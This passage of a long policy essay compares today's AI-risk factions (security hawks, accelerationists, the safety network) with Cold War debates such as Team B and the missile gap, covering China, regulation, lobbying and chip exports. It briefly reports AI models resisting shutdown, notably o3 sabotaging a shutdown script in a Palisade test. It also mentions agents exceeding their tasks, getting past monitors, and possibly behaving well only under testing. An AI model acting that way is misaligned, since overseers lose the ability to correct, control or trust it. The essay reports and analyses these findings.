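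The clearest example is "Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper by Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement about extinction. Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies data for training models. In January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that America must win the AI war.

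The three argued against a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. A rival that saw such a programme nearing success would have good reason to sabotage it, because it would expect the winner either to dominate it or to lose control of the AI and harm it that way. The rival could begin with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and thought it already roughly described relations between the United States and China. They also wanted to keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models away from terrorists, and to make more chips in America.

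The proposal is ingenious, but intelligence agencies would have the difficult job of knowing which project was close to a breakthrough, and a breakthrough in software might leave little for satellites to detect. A government that expected sabotage would spread out its computers and hide them, which would make its rival more nervous. A mistaken strike could start the war that the arrangement is supposed to prevent.

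Even so, the paper shows that the two camps can agree on a lot. Both want the government to test models for dangerous abilities and companies to guard their models against theft. Many people in each camp also support limits on chip sales to China. The Trump administration loosened those limits in 2025 by letting the chipmaker Nvidia resume some sales. The camps disagree over whether the United States should ever slow the most advanced AI work, and on what terms.

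Some safety writers have also helped to spread the idea of a race. In "AI 2027", a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published as a warning in April 2025, fear of losing to China leads American leaders to continue with an AI system they have reason to distrust. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the scenario "speculative science fiction". A reader who believes in the race but doubts that humans would lose control of AI will agree with the hawks.

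### Is China racing?

The case for delaying AI development depends heavily on China. A delay is worthwhile if the reduction in the chance of losing control of AI, multiplied by the harm that losing control would do, is greater than the increase in the chance of falling behind China, multiplied by the harm that falling behind would do. Suppose a three-month delay cuts the chance of losing control from 10 to 8 per cent but raises the chance of falling behind from 10 to 20 per cent. The delay is then worthwhile only if losing control would be more than five times as bad as falling behind. Someone who expects loss of control to cause extinction will readily agree that it would be, unlike someone who expects an expensive accident.

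If China's systems are just as likely to escape control, delay looks worse, because falling behind then also carries some of that risk. But if China slows down as well, r falls to nearly zero and even a small gain in safety justifies the delay. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on what China is trying to do, how close it is and whether it would slow down too.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks, found little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. Its policies mostly concerned using AI in factories, hospitals and public services. He argued that American companies and officials had promoted the idea of a race, that the idea served as a reason to reject regulation, and that a race could become real if China came to believe the United States was seeking permanent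 dominance.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading fits the Chinese government's AI Plus programme of August 2025, which set targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI. It fits some Chinese companies less well. The founder of DeepSeek, whose models alarmed American investors in January 2025, has said he is aiming for general human-level AI. A government can also change its priorities faster than a foreign scholar can document them. His argument most weakens the claim that China would certainly press on whatever the United States did, because that claim depends on China's intentions and the hawks have mostly offered evidence of its abilities.

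The hawks have a better case on AI models' abilities. DeepSeek released its R1 model about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model trained to reason at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming. If the gap is really four months, the delay in the example above would use up most of the American lead.

The gap between released American and Chinese models may not be the true gap. Companies in both countries may be holding back stronger models, so the American lead could be longer or shorter than it appears. The gap also varies with the task and can change a good deal in a year. A company that follows closely, partly by learning from the leader's published work and its models' answers, may not be able to overtake the leader.

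Hawks can fairly conclude from a gap of a few months that the United States has little room to stop alone, but the same gap makes a lasting American lead less plausible. Since 2022 the American government had restricted the chips that China could buy. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, yet DeepSeek came within a few months of OpenAI.

The evidence on whether China would join a slowdown is thin. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, guided by the country's internet regulator, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the loss of human control over AI among the dangers to guard against.

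The framework advises Chinese developers and officials, so by the rule Pipes applied to Soviet texts, it should count for more than a speech to foreigners. But it is not a law, and warning of a danger is easier than giving up a model. Still, it shows that officials in Beijing are willing to treat loss of control as a real possibility. That makes it harder to assume that China would refuse any limit, although it might do so.

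The easiest way to find out whether China would accept limits on AI is to ask. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York research institute, listed talks with China among the priorities for the president's new Super Intelligence Force. The one small precedent is from November 2024, when Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, much as Schmidt's commission had proposed in 2021. Neither government had to give up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other is keeping its word. A limit on training the most capable models would require much more of both governments.

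## The accelerationist case against AI safety regulation

If China agreed to limit its most capable AI models, many security hawks would lose their main reason for opposing American limits. Accelerationists would still object. These investors, founders and writers believe that faster AI development with little regulation does the most good, so they would consider the limits a mistake for both countries.

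Their best-known text is "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which Marc Andreessen posted on 16 October 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and his firm invests heavily in AI. The encyclopedia entry *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* counts about 108 statements in it, many beginning "We believe". Andreessen argues that population growth is slowing and natural resources are finite, so only technology can keep making people richer. He trusts markets to decide which technologies are worth having.

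Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter more than a year earlier and drew on physics. In July 2022 two pseudonymous writers, Beff Jezos and bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which starts from the work of the physicist Jeremy England. He proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb more of it, which might help explain how life began. The two writers thought civilisations and markets continued this process, and that people should advance it by building more intelligence. Forbes later identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google.

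The accelerationists' appeal to physics gives little support to their politics. The fact that nature tends toward an outcome is not a reason to approve of that outcome. The founders also said they had no special allegiance to biological life, which will not reassure anyone who fears that AI could replace people. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes the movement's claim that technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that were true, accelerationists would have no need to campaign against regulation, because it could do no harm.

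Andreessen listed both writers among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, but his own case does not depend on thermodynamics. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* welcomed accelerationism as an overdue corrective to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, while Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* called it a thin philosophical cover for the industry's old impulses. Both assessments could be right, because an argument can serve an investor's interests and still be sound.

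### What a delay would cost

Andreessen argues that AI could prevent many deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down will kill people. He calls such deaths "a form of murder". If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million deaths. Nobody can identify the people whom a missing cure would have saved, so nobody would blame the regulator for their deaths, and this biases how governments judge risk.

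But the same arithmetic can justify a delay. There are about 8 billion people, so a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. If the risk is even 1 per cent, and a year of safety work could remove a tenth of it, the delay would save more lives than it lost. Andreessen's argument therefore works only if the danger is tiny or if regulation would do almost nothing to reduce it.

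The argument about growth also depends on how long the delay lasts. Suppose AI would raise annual growth from 2 to 3 per cent. After 25 years the economy would be about 28 per cent larger than without AI, so a law that prevented AI altogether would be very expensive. Delaying the faster growth by one year would leave later output about 1 per cent lower.

Many rules would not delay anything useful for long. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that some policies would improve safety considerably without hindering innovation much. It wants governments to avoid overregulating now while they build the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they would need in an emergency. A duty to report serious accidents, for example, would not delay a cancer drug. The accelerationists' argument is stronger against a rule requiring official approval before a model is released.

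### The charge of conjecture

Andreessen had argued against catastrophic AI risk four months before the manifesto, in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He wrote that AI is computer code that people own and control, and that evolution has not given it a wish to survive. He asked those predicting disaster for a testable hypothesis and for a result that would prove them wrong. In the manifesto he put such fears in a long line of myths, which *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' says the myth of Frankenstein* (Hagy, 2023) traces from Frankenstein to the Terminator films.

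He was right to ask for a test. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction, but the researchers' reasoning also predicts smaller failures, such as agents going beyond their tasks or getting past their monitors, and both have since happened. These failures show that a system can do something its makers never intended without having an evolved wish to survive, though they don't show that people would lose control permanently.

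In 2026 bayeslord joked that people who had once feared depending on AI were now giving it their social security numbers, and Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reprinted the joke. People did change their minds quickly, but the original fear was that they would come to depend on AI before it failed them, so their dependence is not evidence that AI won't fail them.

Andreessen's own forecasts are no easier to test. According to Jones (2023) in Fortune, he thinks the world's population could grow to 50 billion or more before people settle other planets. An official who ignored every conjecture about AI would also have to ignore this forecast and the predicted cures.

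### Capture and Anthropic

Complying with a rule usually has a fixed cost. A cost of $10 million a year takes a tenth of a company's revenue if it brings in $100 million, but only a thousandth if it brings in $10 billion. Large companies can therefore gain from rules they complain about. When a company or industry bends regulation to its own advantage, this is called regulatory capture. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen warned that some AI executives wanted the government to protect them from start-ups.

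In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, described his fear of what AI might become.

Amodei answered a week later. He said it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law the company had supported, put its main duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The rest of his statement was more conciliatory. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* quotes his claim of "alignment with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy".

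The revenue threshold is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, because a law that spares small companies is a poor way to keep them out of the market. The cost of chips keeps them out much more effectively. The threshold does not rule out self-interest on Anthropic's part, however. The company already published much of what the law required, so complying would cost it less than it would cost some of its large rivals, and it might also gain customers from a reputation for caution.

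Sacks's theory also has trouble explaining what the other large companies did. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that AI companies called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 and later abandoned the position. If regulation mainly protected established companies, more of them should have kept asking for it. Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, almost six times Anthropic's $1.01 million, Transformer reported. Nor was Sacks a neutral judge of other people's interests. Executives from his venture capital firm are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*

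### Who would control AI

The e/acc writers worried more about power than about start-up costs. In a June 2022 post preserved on Know Your Meme, Beff Jezos described the movement as machine-learning engineers rebelling against "technocrats and authoritarians" who wanted to be AI's gatekeepers. Any licensing system needs an official to decide which companies may train powerful models. A bad government could use that authority to reward allies or build tools for watching its citizens. If many developers compete, people can turn to another when one fails or abuses its position.

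The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports this worry, and an administration with a licensing power could have done more damage.

But even when the government stays out, a few companies control much of AI. The AI Now Institute argues that the industry hoards power by controlling the infrastructure and information that others would need to challenge it. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. Accelerationists usually defend models that anyone can download because these spread power more widely, but such models also give criminals abilities that the developer can never take back. The argument about central control is strong against licences but much weaker against a requirement to publish safety tests, which gives outsiders information that only the company would otherwise have.

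### What the accelerationists know

Andreessen has founded and financed companies for three decades. That experience helps him judge how a rule would affect a start-up, but it helps little in judging whether a future AI system would obey its operators. Verdon, who has done research in quantum computing and machine learning, knows more about the technology. The most qualified sceptic about extinction is probably Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. All three did much to create the field, yet LeCun thinks the other two are badly wrong about the danger, so officials cannot settle the question by comparing credentials.

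Andreessen also attacks the idea that credentials should count. The manifesto lists "enemies", which he said were bad ideas and not bad people. They include "the know-it-all credentialed expert worldview" and, according to VentureBeat, trust and safety, the work of preventing abuse on internet services. In the June essay he was more personal, writing that professional AI safety researchers were "paid to be doomers" and that readers should treat their statements accordingly.

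By that rule, readers should also discount an AI investor's optimism. It is better to check the arguments. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tried to do so in a long rebuttal of the manifesto, and Andreessen responded by blocking him on Twitter.

### The fight over state laws

Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so accelerationists have mainly targeted state AI laws. They want Congress to pre-empt these laws, or override them with federal law. Their best argument is that companies sell the same model everywhere, so the strictest large state can in effect write the rules for the whole country. Opponents reply that overriding the states before Congress has set its own standard would leave no rules at all.

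The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to block state AI rules for ten years. The ban was part of a budget bill, which the Senate could pass by a simple majority only if everything in it concerned the budget. A Senate committee therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to comply to get certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

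Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some of the broadband money to states with "onerous" laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules already overrode some state AI laws. By late November, no court had endorsed that theory or the task force's.

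Butler is right about the law, but the pressure may have worked anyway. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on giving people notice. Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so Colorado might have weakened it without the lawsuits.

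The main AI bill in Congress comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The later version, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, and protect children.

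On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan proposed a further change that would defeat much of the accelerationists' purpose. It would make the federal law a minimum and let states keep any law that protected people more, though someone would still have to decide which laws did so. Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed limits on AI and that her party could not wait until 2028 to pass them.

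### Leading the Future and its opponents

The industry's main campaign group, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected the ban on state AI rules. It is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), it set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) compares this effort to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier campaign against regulation.

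Critics of the industry formed rival groups within months, and some of their money came from AI companies too. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) is the source for the table, except for Amodei's gift, which is reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

| Group | Main donors | Aim | General election, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Light rules and one federal law overriding the states | Lost its three competitive races; won safe seats and one Florida race |
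| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked non-profit; Amodei, $1 million | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | Its four main Democrats won; four of its five main Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Making the industry's money a political liability | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Sledge notes that Anthropic said its gifts could not be used for elections. This condition has limited effect, because money for a non-profit's other work can free up other donors' gifts for campaigning.

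The biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores came second. The industry had shown that sponsoring a safety law could draw heavily funded opposition, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

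Most of Leading the Future's other spending showed little about its ability to sway elections. In Texas its Republican arm spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate in primaries that Transformer judged had never been close. Its advertisements seldom discussed what its donors wanted. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, contrasts one that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement with another that called Gober a "MAGA warrior". By Sledge's count, only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the crypto groups used safe seats to inflate their success rates, which helped make members of Congress afraid of them.

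Contrary to the public picture, the industry's critics outspent it in these elections. Gage puts reported campaign spending at $44.4 million for the industry's opponents and $27.9 million for the industry side. Yet Leading the Future and its affiliates had said by April that they had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), and the main committee finished with just over $20 million. Some of the difference probably went on staff and on advertisements that mentioned no candidate, and the April figure may have included pledges. Transformer reported that one affiliate, Build American AI, spent at least $500,000 on advertising to collect a list of more than 500,000 supporters.

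### The midterms and AI law

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Leading the Future had backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, with up to $4.8 million. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline," won the seat.

The results are little help in judging what the money achieved. The Democrats Public First backed won and most of the Republicans it backed lost, as one would expect in a Democratic landslide if the money had made no difference. The two groups that opposed candidates claimed eleven successes, but both counted the defeat of the one candidate they had each opposed. Nine of the ten defeated candidates were Republicans. In the Florida race, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Public First backed the Republican, and the Democrat won.

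Voters' views on AI are easier to see in local ballot measures on data centres, where the industry lost 40 of 41. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but people can call many things a major factor. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local contests.

Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with compulsory testing and official approval for the most powerful models. He wrote the morning after the election, when the Democrats looked likely to have up to 56 senators. With 56, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Trump would still have to sign the bill, or two thirds of each house would have to override his veto. Irwin and colleagues point out that the Democrats also have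 little agreement on what to pass. A voter angry about a data centre's electricity bill may have no opinion on testing models for dangerous abilities, and a party could satisfy that voter without passing a safety law.

### Selling chips to China

Accelerationists and security hawks mostly agree in opposing domestic regulation, and both cite China as a reason. In a June 2023 essay, Andreessen called a Chinese victory in AI the greatest risk of all and recommended a Cold War strategy that he credited to Reagan: "We win, they lose." The two groups disagree about whether American companies should sell China advanced chips.

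The hawks want to stop sales of advanced chips to China. China has skilled engineers and plenty of electricity but cannot make enough of these chips, so each one it buys eases its worst shortage. Sacks and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued that a ban would give Huawei the Chinese market, and that Huawei would use the profits to build better chips and eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. They preferred to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

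Trump largely took their side. In the summer of 2025 he let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within earlier limits. That December he said he would also allow the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Hawks in Congress had tried to make chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress left the measure out of that year's defence bill. Nvidia spent $1.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, up from $80,000 a year earlier, according to Transformer.

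The hawks have the better evidence for the next few years. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips, not money, was his company's problem. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which suggests that Beijing intends to replace American chips even if it can buy them, and will not depend on them for long. Huang's warning about Huawei may prove right later, because a market closed to American chips gives Huawei customers. But an accelerationist who opposes safety rules because China is close behind has to explain why selling China the component it most lacks is the smaller risk.

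## How far the Cold War comparison holds for AI

People on every side of the AI dispute draw on the Cold War. Andreessen borrowed Reagan's slogan, and Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang modelled the standoff they describe on mutual assured destruction. Critics of the race with China point to the missile gap of the late 1950s, when many American experts wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in ICBMs.

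### The missile gap and the "AI gap"

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, two researchers on catastrophic risk, made the missile-gap comparison in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They note that in 1961 American intelligence counted four Soviet ICBMs, all at one site, against about forty American ones. Their other case is the atomic bomb. The scientists who pressed for an American bomb feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In both cases the United States raced against a rival that was not racing, and the weapons arrived sooner as a result. Belfield and Ruhl thought warnings of an "AI gap" with China could lead to another such mistake, partly because a country can fake progress in software more easily than in missiles.

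They thought the scientists, knowing so little, were right to start in 1942, and they wanted better intelligence about what rivals were actually doing. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the same two cases, extends the warning to a supposed gap in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

Two false alarms are too few to show how often such alarms are false. Wohlstetter found that the Pentagon made the opposite mistake in the 1960s, repeatedly underestimating how large the Soviet force would become. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made the estimators slow to believe in a real buildup. Also, only some of Belfield and Ruhl's evidence about AI still holds. The United States and its allies still dominate the supply of advanced chips, but DeepSeek came within months of the leading American models less than three years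 after the article appeared.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Their paper was published by the National Institute for Public Policy, which also reprinted parts of Team B's report. They argue that China would sign an agreement on AI and then cheat, as they say the Soviet Union did, while American courts would hold American companies to it. They add that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also argue that inspectors could not check compliance, because the same model can help both a lawyer and a fraudster and leave nothing to count. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument. Instead of an agreement, they want the United States to deny China chips, chipmaking tools and access to American models.

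Their prediction of cheating rests on China's record in trade agreements and on the nature of its government. The second argument resembles Team B's reasoning about Moscow. Being behind can also be a reason to keep an agreement. The Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty partly because it expected to lose a race in missile defence. Their point about inspection is stronger, but it conflicts with their proposal to deny China chips. Officials can enforce that denial only if they can track where chips go, and a government that can do so could also check part of an agreement. Inspecting chips already inside China would still need Beijing's consent.

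### Who plays Team B?

None of these comparisons involves Team B or the CPD. The three that follow do not come from any published source, and each assigns the roles differently. In the first, hawks and accelerationists challenge an established safety community, as Team B challenged the CIA. In the second, safety advocates are the outsiders, warning that officials underestimate a danger. The third likens accelerationists to the George C. Marshall Institute, a research group that three physicists founded in 1984 and that later disputed the science of global warming.

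| | Team B and the CPD | Marshall Institute | AI security hawks | Accelerationists | AI safety network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about danger | Officials underestimate the Soviet Union | Scientists exaggerate global warming | Officials underestimate China | Experts exaggerate the risk from AI | Officials underestimate the risk from AI |
| Secret evidence | Team B saw the CIA's; the CPD had none | None | Some have security clearances | Investors see inside their own companies | Some work at AI companies or test unreleased models |
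| Selection of experts | Bush and the PFIAB chose known hawks | Its founders chose themselves | Congress and two departments appointed Schmidt's commission | Self-selected | Mostly self-selected, though funders choose whom to train |
| Funding | Members, Packard and the Scaife family | Conservative foundations, later ExxonMobil | Government, technology companies and foundations | AI investors and companies | Moskovitz and Tuna, Tallinn, and Anthropic |
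| Route into office | Posts under Reagan | White House briefings | Posts under Biden and Trump | Posts under Trump | Fellowships, and posts under Biden |
| Can events prove the claim wrong? | Yes for weapons, hardly for aims | Yes for temperatures, but it could always ask for more proof | Yes for China's abilities, less for its aims | Yes, but perhaps only through a disaster | Yes for near-term forecasts, not usefully for extinction |

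### Hawks and accelerationists as the challengers

The hawks resemble Team B in what they claim and sometimes in how they argue, but the accelerationists do not, because they tell officials to worry less. An alliance of the two has to argue that the experts underestimate one threat and overestimate another, which Team B never had to do.

The comparison also requires an established community that could be displaced. Arms controllers had an agency that Congress created in 1961, and by 1972 they had a treaty. The AI safety network's biggest gain in Washington was Biden's executive order, which lasted less than fifteen months. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* describes a group that has no formal membership, is held together by shared concerns and cannot be precisely defined. Haas's epistemic communities share standards for weighing evidence as well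 as a common worry, and it is doubtful that the safety network has such standards.

People with ties to the network also helped to make hawkish policy, as if arms controllers had written part of the CPD's programme. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* repeats Wired magazine's finding that a few officials did much of the work, including Jason Matheny, who had once studied existential risk at Oxford. Transformer has little reason to invent this connection, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for much of the network.

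The use of secret evidence also differed. In 1976 outsiders asked to see what the government knew. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

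### Safety advocates as Team B

Hawks and accelerationists would probably prefer this version. Safety advocates often reason from the worst case, say that officials are too calm and, like the CPD, have taken their argument to the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that safety groups were recruiting online content creators to warn about AI. It added that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. That is compatible with the median estimate of 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of researchers, which did not ask whether the danger was imminent.

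Team B's worst mistake was to treat the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine-detection system as a sign that one might be hidden. Some safety researchers argue that a dangerous model would behave well in tests so that its developer would release it. If they are right, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of danger unless a dangerous model would do better in the tests than a safe one. Unlike Team B, the researchers have separate evidence that hiding is possible. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer models have more control over what their written reasoning shows.

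Team B also tended to read Soviet war plans as if they would be carried out automatically. Arms Control Wonk calls this "doctrinal literalism" and points out that leaders have to approve such plans and have so far always refused. Scenarios of AI disaster can go wrong in a similar way if everyone in them carries on as before despite mounting warnings. "AI 2027" partly avoids this by offering two endings, one of which depends on a decision to slow down.

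A warning that gives a date is useful because it can turn out to be wrong. Team B thought a Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Both warnings give dates, but they claim only that something "might" or "could" happen, so they would not be wrong if it didn't. A probability would have been more informative, and it would let others measure accuracy across many such forecasts.

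The comparison is weakest on expertise and openness. Hinton and Bengio helped to invent the technology they are worried about, whereas Team B assessed Soviet missile forces from the outside. Team B's report was also secret, while safety researchers publish many of their experiments, so critics can repeat them.

### Accelerationists and the Marshall Institute

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, two historians of science, cover Team B and the Marshall Institute in the same chapter of *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) because they see the institute as a product of the same Cold War politics. Robert Jastrow, Frederick Seitz and William Nierenberg founded the institute to support Reagan's planned missile defence, while thousands of scientists were pledging to refuse money for the project. Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, had earlier helped the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds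 give away $45 million for medical research.

As the Cold War ended, the institute turned to the climate. In 1989 it published a report that attributed most of the warming up to then to changes in the sun, and its three founders briefed White House staff. Oreskes and Conway argue that the founders feared environmental regulation as a step towards socialism. To get officials to wait, they only had to make the science look unsettled.

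Some accelerationist writing is similar. Andreessen asks for a kind of proof that nobody can give in advance, and he has a more direct financial interest in the answer than the Marshall Institute's founders had. The word "technopanic" has a partly similar effect, because it shifts attention from the machines to the people who worry about them. But the Abundance Institute's *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, which uses the term throughout, concedes that algorithmic systems can pose real threats and that many critics argue in a levelheaded way.

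The comparison is flawed because Oreskes and Conway's case depends on there being settled science to cast doubt on. By 1990 climate scientists had measurements, well-tested physics and an international panel to assess them. AI researchers have no comparable agreement about the risk of catastrophe, and LeCun's dissent is an ordinary scientific disagreement.

The AI industry is also divided in a way that the tobacco and oil industries were not. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) notes that Amodei, Altman and Musk now back calls to slow AI down, perhaps for selfish reasons. No tobacco company asked the government to slow down the cigarette business. The comparison best describes the part of the industry that funds Leading the Future.

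### AI models are not the Soviet Union

Researchers can experiment on AI models, which nobody could do with the Politburo in 1976. Anyone with access to a model can put it in the same situation a hundred times, change one sentence and repeat the test. Dodge and Hochberg cite a May 2025 test by Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The situation was artificial, and the result is weak evidence about later models. But other researchers could check it within days, while historians had to wait until the 1990s for comparable evidence about Soviet leaders.

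Tests of AI models help only the people who can run them. Bush could show Team B the CIA's files because the government owned them. AI companies own the strongest models, their training records and their incident logs, and in the United States they mostly decide what to share. A president who wanted a Team B on AI would need the companies' cooperation or a law. Outsiders also know little about China's unreleased models, according to a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

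A rival state has its own aims and can change them in response to what others do, whereas a developer can retrain a model or switch it off, at least for now. The question of motives remains, though, and is the subject of alignment research. Mirror-imaging is a risk here as well. People make that mistake when they expect an AI system to crave power as a dictator does, or to share their common sense.

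Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, also distinguishes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and another between two superpowers. In the 1970s, American companies did not race each other to deploy missiles. Part of the problem is easier today, because Washington can slow a race between American companies with an ordinary law, whereas it needed Moscow's consent to limit Soviet missiles.

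The race with China may not have a winner in the usual sense. Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, points out that the race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks, so a leader who speeds up often speeds up competitors too. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and concluded that "arms race" was the wrong term. Dodge and Hochberg agree that AI is not a class of weapon, but they cite this to argue against a treaty. Both can be right, since a ceiling on the whole technology makes little sense if AI is more like electricity, but governments could still agree on limits for a particular use, such as control of nuclear weapons.

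### An experiment in organised disagreement

The Team B exercise set two sides against each other, with nobody to say what either had learned. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried another method, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what happened.

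The organisers recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament. Nine were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and two were specialists. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar experts whom the organisers expected to put the chance above 10 per cent. The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

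For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a private forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks each of them had a call with someone from the other side, and had to summarise that person's view before arguing with it. They also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. They and the organisers came up with about 250.

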